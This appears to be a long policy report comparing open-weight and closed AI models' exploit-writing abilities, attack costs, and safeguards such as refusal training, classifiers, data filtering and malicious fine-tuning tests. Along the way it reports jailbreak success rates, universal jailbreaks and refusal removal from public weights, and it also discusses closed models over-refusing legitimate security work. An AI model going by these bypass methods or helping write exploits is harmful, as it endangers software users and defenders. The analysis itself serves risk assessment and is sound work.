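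UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI published the weights. On average, it reached step 17 of the 32 in "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. On ExploitBench, it earned 32 per cent of the flags but did not run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on 20.

The institutes gave no lag for Kimi K3, and estimates vary with the measure used. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in February and Mythos Preview 22 in April. If no other closed model came between them, Mythos Preview was the first to reach Kimi K3's average of 17, and the lag to 27 July is 111 days. But Kimi K3's average was much closer to that of Opus 4.6, and measured from that model the lag would be more than five months. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which no closed model had done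 before April. By that standard it was less than four months behind, although one success in ten shows little more than that the model can do it. No lag can be computed for running code through a flaw in V8, because Kimi K3 had not yet caught up with closed models on that task.

### GLM-5.3 and the score that depended on a setting

GLM-5.3 came closest of any open-weight model to the April jump. Z.ai had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported Z.ai's scores of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym and 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cyber.

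Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarised the result as near parity. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and Z.ai has reasons to want a high score, so a test by someone with no product to sell is especially useful.

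Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, reported on 2 October that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, based on its test of GLM-5.2. It then tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in the same way. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, says GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 of a possible 16 points, while its predecessor had averaged 2.80.

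The institute found from the records that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any good exploits it may have written for those tasks were not graded. The records also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4 per cent of its turns. The institute changed three settings in the control program so that the program sent earlier reasoning back to the model, included the reasoning it received in the conversation, and explicitly requested reasoning mode. GLM-5.3 then submitted something on every task and averaged 8.34 points, while GLM-5.2's average rose only to 3.37.

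Changing three settings multiplied the score by nearly fourteen, though the institute could not determine which change mattered most. If testers fail to get a model to show what it can do, a process called elicitation, the result looks just like a lack of ability unless someone reads the records. An attacker with the weights can try as many settings as they like, so a low score from one set-up is weak evidence that a model is safe.

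The new result is close to Z.ai's, since 54.4 per cent is 8.70 points. CAISI's figure was about 9.8, but CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one. The table gives ExploitBench scores as percentages of the available points. It uses the Japanese figures for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from after the change of settings. CAISI's second figure for GLM-5.2 and its figure for Kimi K3 come from the joint test with UK AISI.

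| Model | CAISI | Japan's institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4 and 24 | 21.0 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | about 61 | 52.1 | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1 | 32.6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7 | – | – |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2 | – | – |
| Mythos 5 (closed) | – | – | 78.0 |

The Japanese institute did not retest Opus 4.8 with the new settings, so it probably overstates GLM-5.3's lead over that model. But GLM-5.3's 52 per cent is also above CAISI's higher score for Opus 4.8. By late August an open-weight model was better at this task than a closed model that had been on general sale in early July.

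The most recent estimate to combine many tests, published by Epoch AI on 16 October, uses an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models and matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with the April jump depends on the date one counts back from. Counting from the release of the weights gives late January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, while counting from the day of publication gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes Mythos Preview's announcement.

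Epoch's figure is higher than AISI's four to seven months, but the two organisations used different tests and different models, which can easily produce a two-month difference. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind between July and October.

### Was Mythos Preview's lead under five months?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). CAISI later measured it at 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out on 28 August, scored 54.4 per cent in Z.ai's run. The lag between Anthropic's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights was 143 days, or about 4.7 months. Measured to Z.ai's announcement instead, the lag was 129 days.

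The 143-day lag is correct under the rule given above, because Mythos Preview was the first of these closed models to score at least 54.4. But GLM-5.3 did not reach Mythos Preview's 57.2 in that run, so 143 days is only a lower limit on how long an open-weight model took to equal Mythos Preview. The figure is easily used to argue that an open-weight model caught up with the most alarming closed model of the spring in under five months, but it does not show that.

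The two scores also come from different testers with different control programs. The Japanese test shows how much this can matter, even though its final score happened to be close to Z.ai's. CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.3, about 61 per cent, would put it ahead of Mythos Preview only if CAISI counted the best of three attempts for both models. A best-of-three score is never lower than the average of the same attempts and is usually higher.

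GLM-5.3 looks considerably further behind in finished exploits than the three-percentage-point gap in average scores suggests. An attacker cannot do much with an exploit that stops halfway. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 could read or change memory inside V8's sandbox on 31 flaws, close to Mythos Preview's 35 in Lee and Brumley's tests, but it ran its own code on only seven, against Mythos Preview's 18. GLM-5.3 had one attempt per flaw and Mythos Preview had three, which accounts for some of the difference.

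GLM-5.3 may also have benefited from remembering answers. It appeared more than four months after Mythos Preview, so its training data could have included more writing about the 41 flaws. The Japanese institute says it cannot tell from its results whether a model recalled a technique or worked it out.

An Epoch AI report from 29 October suggests that GLM-5.3's skill extends beyond the benchmark. It said the model had built working exploits for six Firefox releases using security fixes that Mozilla had published in the source code but not yet delivered to users. Those fixes were recent and in a different browser, so memorised V8 exploits would have been of little use.

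On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend for closed models. If open-weight models followed that trend six months behind, they would have needed about 13 months to match Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came close on ExploitBench in less than five months. Developers of open-weight models may catch up with a sudden jump faster than with steady progress, perhaps because they then know that such a capability is possible and worth training for. Or ExploitBench may make GLM-5.3 look better than it is, which would fit Epoch's finding of six to seven months if those months are counted from August. The evidence supports a lag of about five to seven months for this jump, though the lower limit is more certain than the upper one.

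### Why finding flaws converged first

The day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it compared the open-weight model with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted successor to Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen reported that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, with 84.5 per cent to Mythos 5's 83.8. It scored much lower on ExploitBench, with 54.4 per cent to 78.0.

CyberGym's main task, causing a crash from a description of the flaw, is the easy part of an attack. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Mythos Preview Surpasses SCONE-bench Results in Smart Contract Exploitation* quotes Anthropic's observation that every language model it tested on ExploitBench could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress inside V8's sandbox. So when GLM-5.3 came out, closed frontier models had been capable of this kind of exploit-writing for about six months, while open-weight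 developers had had much longer to catch up on causing crashes.

It is also easier to train a model to cause crashes. A developer can collect thousands of old flaws, have the model attack them and automatically reward it for each crash. Software can check a finished exploit automatically too, but the model has to complete many more steps before it gets any reward. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack. Small differences in how reliably models complete each step add up over the whole attack, as they do on a cyber range.

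Part of the apparent convergence comes from comparing scores instead of dates. A six-month lag produces a large score gap while closed models are improving quickly, but it may produce a gap of only a point or two once they approach the top of a test. CyberGym scores rose from 22 per cent for the best model in the original paper to about 84 per cent for both Mythos 5 and GLM-5.3, and the flaws that remain may be hard for every model. Open-weight models may therefore still have lagged in finding flaws despite the equal CyberGym scores, and the 24-point gap on ExploitBench doesn't mean that their lag in exploiting flaws was especially long.

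The exploitation gap can also close quickly. GLM-5.2 did not reach the top tier of ExploitBench on any of the 41 flaws in the Japanese test, but GLM-5.3 reached it on eight. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai published the two models about ten weeks apart and built them on the same base model. The improvement therefore came from further training, and Z.ai did not have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of the work. An assessment of open-weight exploit risk based on GLM-5.2's score in June would have been out of date by the end of August.

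### What an attack costs to run

Open-weight models are cheaper to use as well as harder to control. A full run on "The Last Ones" cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

One Opus run costs as much as about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the price of a successful attack is more informative than the price of an attempt. Extra runs are a real advantage when a model succeeds occasionally, as Kimi K3 did in one run out of ten. They help much less when a model gets stuck at the same step every time, and neither GLM-5.2 nor V4-Pro got anywhere near the end of the network on average.

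The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost $679, according to 日本時事新聞. The model ran its own code on seven flaws, so each of those exploits cost about $97, including the failures. It needed more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the first tier, 11.3 million on average, but cost less, at $3.70 against $7.26. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Firefox exploits, which are closer to what a criminal would want, at roughly $1,000 each. Both costs per exploit are small compared with the $10,000 that Google offers for a new V8 exploit.

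These prices mostly assume that someone else runs the model. A customer who pays the developer's advertised rate sends every request to the developer's computers, where the developer could monitor it. An attacker who wants privacy has to run the weights on other machines, and the strongest models need powerful hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented H200, B200 and B300 data-centre processors, using a version that stores each parameter in one byte. eWeek puts the base model at 700 billion parameters, so the weights alone take up about 700 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least five of them, plus room for its working data. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3 at 320 billion parameters, which would need three. Both models are too big for a home computer, unlike 2023's Llama 2, which ran on two processors.

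Renting makes this affordable for many attackers but removes some of the price advantage. If a server with eight such processors costs $30 an hour, the Japanese test's 74.5 hours of recorded running time would have cost about $2,200, more than three times the estimate from advertised prices. A server can work on many tasks at once, which lowers the cost per task for a criminal group that keeps it busy but doesn't help an amateur who wants one exploit. The Japanese institute also mentions reports of intruders who paid nothing because they installed an open-weight model on cloud computers they had taken over.

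Attackers with the least hardware therefore have to wait longer than the lag alone would suggest. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. If that also holds for cyber capability, people with a good gaming computer would have a model comparable to Mythos Preview by the spring of 2027. But Epoch measured general ability, and small models may do less well in long attacks than on Epoch's tests.

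## Why safeguards last less well on open weights, in cyber and in biology

An attacker who runs a model on private machines avoids most of the measures that keep people from misusing a closed one. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights. These may still help in biology, where a developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. They help less in cyber, because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it.

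### What protects a closed model

Developers of closed models use several safeguards at once, most of them outside the weights, so a harmful request that gets past one may fail at the next.

| Safeguard | On a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The model never learns some dangerous material | Every copy has the same gap until someone fills it |
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | Every copy starts with it, but it isn't permanent |
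| Classifiers | Separate programs block suspicious requests and answers | They work only if whoever runs the model installs them |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse across many requests | The developer cannot see private use |
| Identity checks and bans | The developer chooses its customers and can drop them | Anyone can download the file |
| Repair and withdrawal | The developer fixes a weakness or retires the model for everyone | Old copies keep working |

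People who have a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, so CAISI treats its tests of GLM-5.2's refusals as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Developers can also publish classifiers. Mistral AI released one called Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can install one and watch for abuse, much as a closed developer would, but a criminal running the model on a rented server has no reason to do so.

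*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Of these precautions, only the training is built into the weights.

Safeguards outside the weights seem to provide most of the protection against exploit-writing. GPT-5.5's success in ExploitGym, for example, disappeared once OpenAI's filters were on. If its refusal training was the same with and without the filters, that training stopped very little by itself.

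Bans matter because they limit how many times an attacker can try. Suppose one harmful request in a hundred gets through, and the attempts are independent. An attacker then has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and about a 95 per cent chance in 300. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the attacker can open another, but that takes time and may leave evidence. Someone with the weights can keep trying in private.

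### How GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 responded to testers

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 cyber requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and kept the most effective one. With that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and its responses tended to become less detailed.

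By contrast, the model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI set it, which looked like ordinary technical work. The sample is small, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still accept ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time. But the result fits CAISI's view that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when nothing in the request is openly malicious.

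CAISI also asked the models sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored willingness and detail but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how well the safeguards work and can't establish how dangerous the answers are.

In these tests the US models had the filters that ordinary customers get, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added safeguards. This is the right comparison for judging which model an attacker would find easier to misuse. It doesn't show that US developers are better at refusal training, because their filters may have blocked many of the requests.

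SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, found a wider gap. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI and CAISI probably got different refusal rates for GLM-5.2 because CAISI's 30 cyber requests were openly malicious, while dual-use tasks, by definition, also have legitimate purposes.

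The additional training Z.ai described for GLM-5.3 did not make the model hard to misuse. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Even at the lower rate, an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but Anthropic chose the attacks, so the Claude result needs an independent repeat. The GLM-5.3 result is more credible because two outside organisations had already found that the model's predecessor would do offensive work.

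FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reports in *Security Stress Test* that a publicly known bypass for DeepSeek's previous model still worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have fixed the weakness in the new release but apparently did not.

### Keeping dangerous biology out of the weights

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse certain requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in its weights. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a capability is extremely hard to remove once it is in the base model, which is the model produced by the first and largest stage of training, before the developer trains it to hold conversations or refuse requests. Some researchers have therefore tried to stop models from acquiring dangerous knowledge at all.

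*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment, which filtered training data in two stages. A simple program first searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed any document that contained fewer than two of them. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training collection passed. A small language model then read the rest and decided which to drop. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document that the first had caught.

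They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. They tested the models with questions on topics such as virology and bioweapons, as a proxy for knowledge of the truly hazardous facts. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge.

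For open weights, it matters more whether someone can put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues tried by training the filtered models on scientific texts about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards had been added after their original training. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the main alternative safeguard. This matters because honest users often adapt a model to their own data and could remove a safeguard by accident.

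O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much training. Their attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and someone who can afford that can usually afford more. They expect good training texts to be harder to get than computing time. Their own texts came from a research collection that cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and was designed to be fairly harmless. Dangerous texts would probably take more expertise to assemble, though nobody knows how much training on them an attacker would need.

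In later work, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested two of these models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse, within the limited number of runs and training steps they used. A developer who wants to claim that a filtered model will continue to lack the filtered information therefore has to test it against varied attacks.

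Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Adding a safeguard that scrambles how the model processes such material helped, but none of their defences withstood retraining combined with supplied texts. They argue that a model offers limited extra help to someone who can find the information with a search tool anyway. This is only partly convincing, because a novice who has found the right paper may still need it explained. The same weakness does make filtering less of a hindrance to legitimate scientists, since a virologist can give the model the papers missing from its training data.

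It is also unclear whether the results apply to the models people worry about. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the models in the experiment. A larger model might infer some of the filtered material from ordinary biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data. It also notes that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents loses good material.

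*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises another objection to filtering, which is that the same methods can suppress information about historical events or political views. If a developer publishes a filtered dataset, others may train on it without knowing what is missing. The objection applies to any filter, but it is weaker against a short, public list of hazardous biology topics than against a secret government list.

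### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents, but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse, which need no special facts. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and sometimes ended up with models that were easier to manipulate.

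Hacking doesn't fit either description exactly, but much of it fails the test for filtering. Knowledge of software flaws appears in bug reports, textbooks, records of past repairs and the code itself. Programmers need this knowledge too. Adding the missing check to the dental practice's booking program requires understanding what a patient could do without it, and writing safe C requires knowing how programs misuse memory. Removing everything that teaches an attacker about flaws would also remove much of what makes a model good at programming, and coding is a large part of what developers such as Z.ai sell.

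Attack skill may therefore come largely from coding skill. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert, who studies open-weight models, guesses that training a model to be superhuman at coding would give it most of its attack skill. He points out that developers can improve a model's coding with public data, unlike its skills in medicine or law. He doesn't know how much expert knowledge went into Mythos Preview, and calls this a substantial source of uncertainty.

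GLM-5.3 is the best test of the idea so far. Z.ai titled its announcement "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), which suggests that the attack skill appeared as a by-product. Further training on the base it shares with GLM-5.2 was enough to more than double the ExploitBench score. (That base has about 753 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis, so GLM-5.3 would need six H200 processors, not the three that a figure of 320 billion implies.)

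But "emergent" only partly explains the gain, because Z.ai also had the model practise hacking, as Axios reported. Since the base was unchanged, further training was enough to turn a general-purpose model into a strong exploit-writer. Finding out how much of the gain came from better coding, rather than from hacking practice, would require training the same base on coding alone and then testing it.

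The material for teaching a model about security is also much easier to get than hazardous biology. *RedSage* (2026) describes how a research team building a cybersecurity language model trained a classifier to pick security texts out of a large general collection, then added about 459,000 documents from trusted security sources. Those documents alone came to about 0.7 billion tokens, more than twice as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore biological knowledge. Training on security texts doesn't by itself make a model good at writing exploits, but if a developer filtered these texts out, other people could find them again without an expensive team of experts.

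Some parts of hacking may be narrow enough to filter out of training data. For instance, escaping V8's sandbox takes specialised techniques that relatively few people write about. Filtering out those writings might slow a model down at such work without much harming its ordinary programming. O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology, so their results don't show how much such a filter would reduce coding ability or how long the model would lack the techniques. A model that can program and run its own experiments might also rediscover them.

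### What a developer can choose to publish

In biology, a developer may be able to release a model weakened by filtering its training data. Most customers never ask about modifying viruses, and the filtered models did not do measurably worse on general tests. The developer would have to decide to do this before training, because filtering can't be applied to an existing base model. It would also have to repeat the experiment at full size, with strong attempts to restore the missing knowledge, because the approach is promising but not yet proven.

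In cyber, developers are closer to having only two options, publishing the model or keeping it closed. A developer could still leave hacking practice out of the training, and GLM-5.2's lower score suggests that this might matter. But once the base model is public, other people can add the practice themselves. They would need expertise and a lot of computing power, so the omission would hold back amateurs for longer than a well-funded group. It would also make the model less useful for defense, because a model that can't tell whether a flaw is exploitable is less help in deciding which flaws to fix first.

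### Refusals also stop defenders

All this assumes that a closed model's safeguards can separate attackers from everyone else. In biology they can at least refuse a narrow set of questions that few people need to ask, but in cyber, attackers and defenders often make identical requests. Anthropic's framework for jailbreaks of its Fable models has a category of "high-risk dual use" activities, such as gaining higher privileges on a system or moving from one machine to another, which are also part of security professionals' daily work. Defenders regularly carry out even some of the activities that Anthropic prohibits, such as evading defences.

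Most people who make exploit requests are presumably honest, so even a good classifier can block mostly legitimate requests. Suppose one exploit request in a thousand comes from a criminal, and a classifier blocks 95 per cent of criminal requests and 5 per cent of legitimate ones. It would then block more than 50 legitimate requests for every criminal one. Making it less strict would help defenders but let more criminal requests through.

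A security team might therefore want a model that accepts all ten exploit tasks, as GLM-5.2 did, and would have had no use for Opus 4.7's constant refusals. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 against an attacker after a commercial frontier model had refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, accept that its abilities can also benefit defenders.

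Attackers can also bypass safeguards on closed models. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who can use one of these jailbreaks gains less from an open-weight release, at least until the developer finds and fixes the flaw.

These replies show that filters on requests are a poor way to control dual-use cyber work. Closed models can still offer some protection, because a developer that can't tell whether a request is legitimate can ask who is making it. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A registered security team can then get help that the developer refuses to strangers. Publishing the weights removes this option, so in cyber, losing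 control over access is more serious than losing any particular filter.

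## What developers decided and which risk they cited

Because releasing a model's weights is irreversible, a developer has to decide beforehand how dangerous the model could become. OpenAI made that judgement in August 2025, considering mostly biological risk, and released the weights. Anthropic later limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its cyber capability. A year after OpenAI's release, Z.ai cited the same risk when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3, though only for two weeks.

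### OpenAI tries to make its own model dangerous

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets almost anyone use and modify them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has about 117 billion parameters and is compressed enough to fit on one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

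OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help towards a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without the model. Biology was a more pressing concern than cyber because OpenAI had recently treated one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, but judged all its models to be well below High in cyber.

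The unmodified gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area. But attackers can retrain a model once they have its weights, so OpenAI also tried to find out how harmful retraining could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model to be as harmful as possible and then tests it. They write that the developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates for the released model don't measure what it could do after an attacker retrains it.

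They imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training software and more than $1 million for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than the developers who had removed Llama 2's refusals for about $200.

Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and they rewarded the model for complying. It soon refused almost no unsafe requests, and it did as well as before on a test of general scientific knowledge.

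### What the hostile training did in biology

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to answer questions with a web browser, because it had found that browsing raised biology scores substantially. The training material included public question sets and an unpublished one on tacit knowledge, the know-how that specialists rarely write down. In early trials, the model lagged experts most in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so Wallace and colleagues took real procedures from the internet, had OpenAI's closed model o3 insert errors, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

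They then gave the model four tests of their own. For one, biologists with doctorates wrote 52 procedures they had used and that nobody could find online, then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. The model had to work out the mistake. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, ran four more tests.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so if the hostile version of gpt-oss did not outperform o3, gpt-oss was presumably below High too. To make the comparison strict, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse. On their own tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, the two were about equal on average.

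Retraining raised the model's score on long questions about planning a biological attack from zero to above that of human experts. The released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, so part of the gain came from removing the refusals. The retrained model still did worse than experts at debugging procedures, which matters more when an experiment has gone wrong.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On three of their four biology tests, at least one of these models came close to the retrained gpt-oss. gpt-oss was clearly ahead on the test with the unpublished procedures, and it beat DeepSeek's model by about three to five points on SecureBio's tests. The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because only gpt-oss had received the hostile training.

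OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. This seems to have achieved little. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general capability and was trained without halving the biology data, did no better on biology once its refusals were removed. This suggests that a model can learn much the same biology from half the documents. The result is consistent with that of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter removed nearly all the relevant documents.

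### What it did in cyber

Wallace and colleagues trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a terminal, attack tools and a web browser that blocked sites containing solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges and five small cyber ranges, four easy and one medium, for the final test.

The extra training raised gpt-oss's score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error, leaving it below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the ranges without hints. Other methods, such as training on another model's successful solutions or letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points.

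The methods that had worked in biology helped little on the cyber tasks. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals changed nothing. Browsing produced useful information only 4 per cent of the time. The model failed mostly because it misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with security.

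Attackers can also retry after a failure. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would risk being detected each time.

### Why OpenAI published, and how the test has aged

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cyber even after the hostile training. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, and concluded that it would not. It did not list the same question for cyber. Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their only baseline in cyber and did not compare gpt-oss with other open-weight models there. Omitting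 that comparison was reasonable in August 2025, since no model they tested could finish even an easy cyber range unaided.

The decision rested on both marginal risk and the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues recommended considering total risk too, since many small advances could together reach that threshold. They also noted that a real attacker might do better than they had, because their agent software was simple and their training material contained no real zero-days.

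Results from GLM-5.3 a year later were another reason for caution. Wallace and colleagues had found that cyber training did little for gpt-oss, but GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench after Z.ai trained the same base model further. The two results are compatible because Wallace and colleagues trained a weaker model on a few hundred puzzles, while Z.ai trained a stronger one on long, varied software tasks. A test like OpenAI's shows only what the testers' own training could achieve with one model. If Z.ai had run a small version of that test on GLM-5.2 in June, it might well have missed the gains that its own larger training run achieved by August.

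### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was a closed model, so Anthropic's decision in April 2026 was about who could use it, not whether to publish the weights. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It cited the risk of cyberattack, because the model could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic expected this ability to spread to many other models and wanted defenders to have a head start.

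Anthropic therefore assumed that other developers would catch up. If GLM-5.3 counts as the model that caught up, the head start lasted 143 days, about ten times as long as Z.ai's later delay.

Anthropic then kept the restriction for the successor model, Mythos 5. According to Baptista and Chen, Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. Anthropic can therefore offer one model to two groups of customers under different rules.

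Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had made a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI introduced a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. OpenAI requires users of its security models to register, so making these models more permissive is compatible with concern about cyber risk.

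### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the model's safeguards. In the meantime, it would give access to selected launch partners and gradually add more. Baptista and Chen noticed that the wording resembled Project Glasswing's.

Z.ai named cyber as the risk. Its model card for GLM-5.3 says the cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* helps explain the surprise. It reports that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend the improvement in exploiting them. Z.ai had therefore made one decision about cyber risk well before August, by choosing what to train the model on.

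The GLM-5.3 model card does not mention biology. Z.ai may have tested the model on biology without publishing the results, but prospective users have no way of knowing. The omission matters because CAISI had found in July that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than US models.

#### What Z.ai tested and what changed

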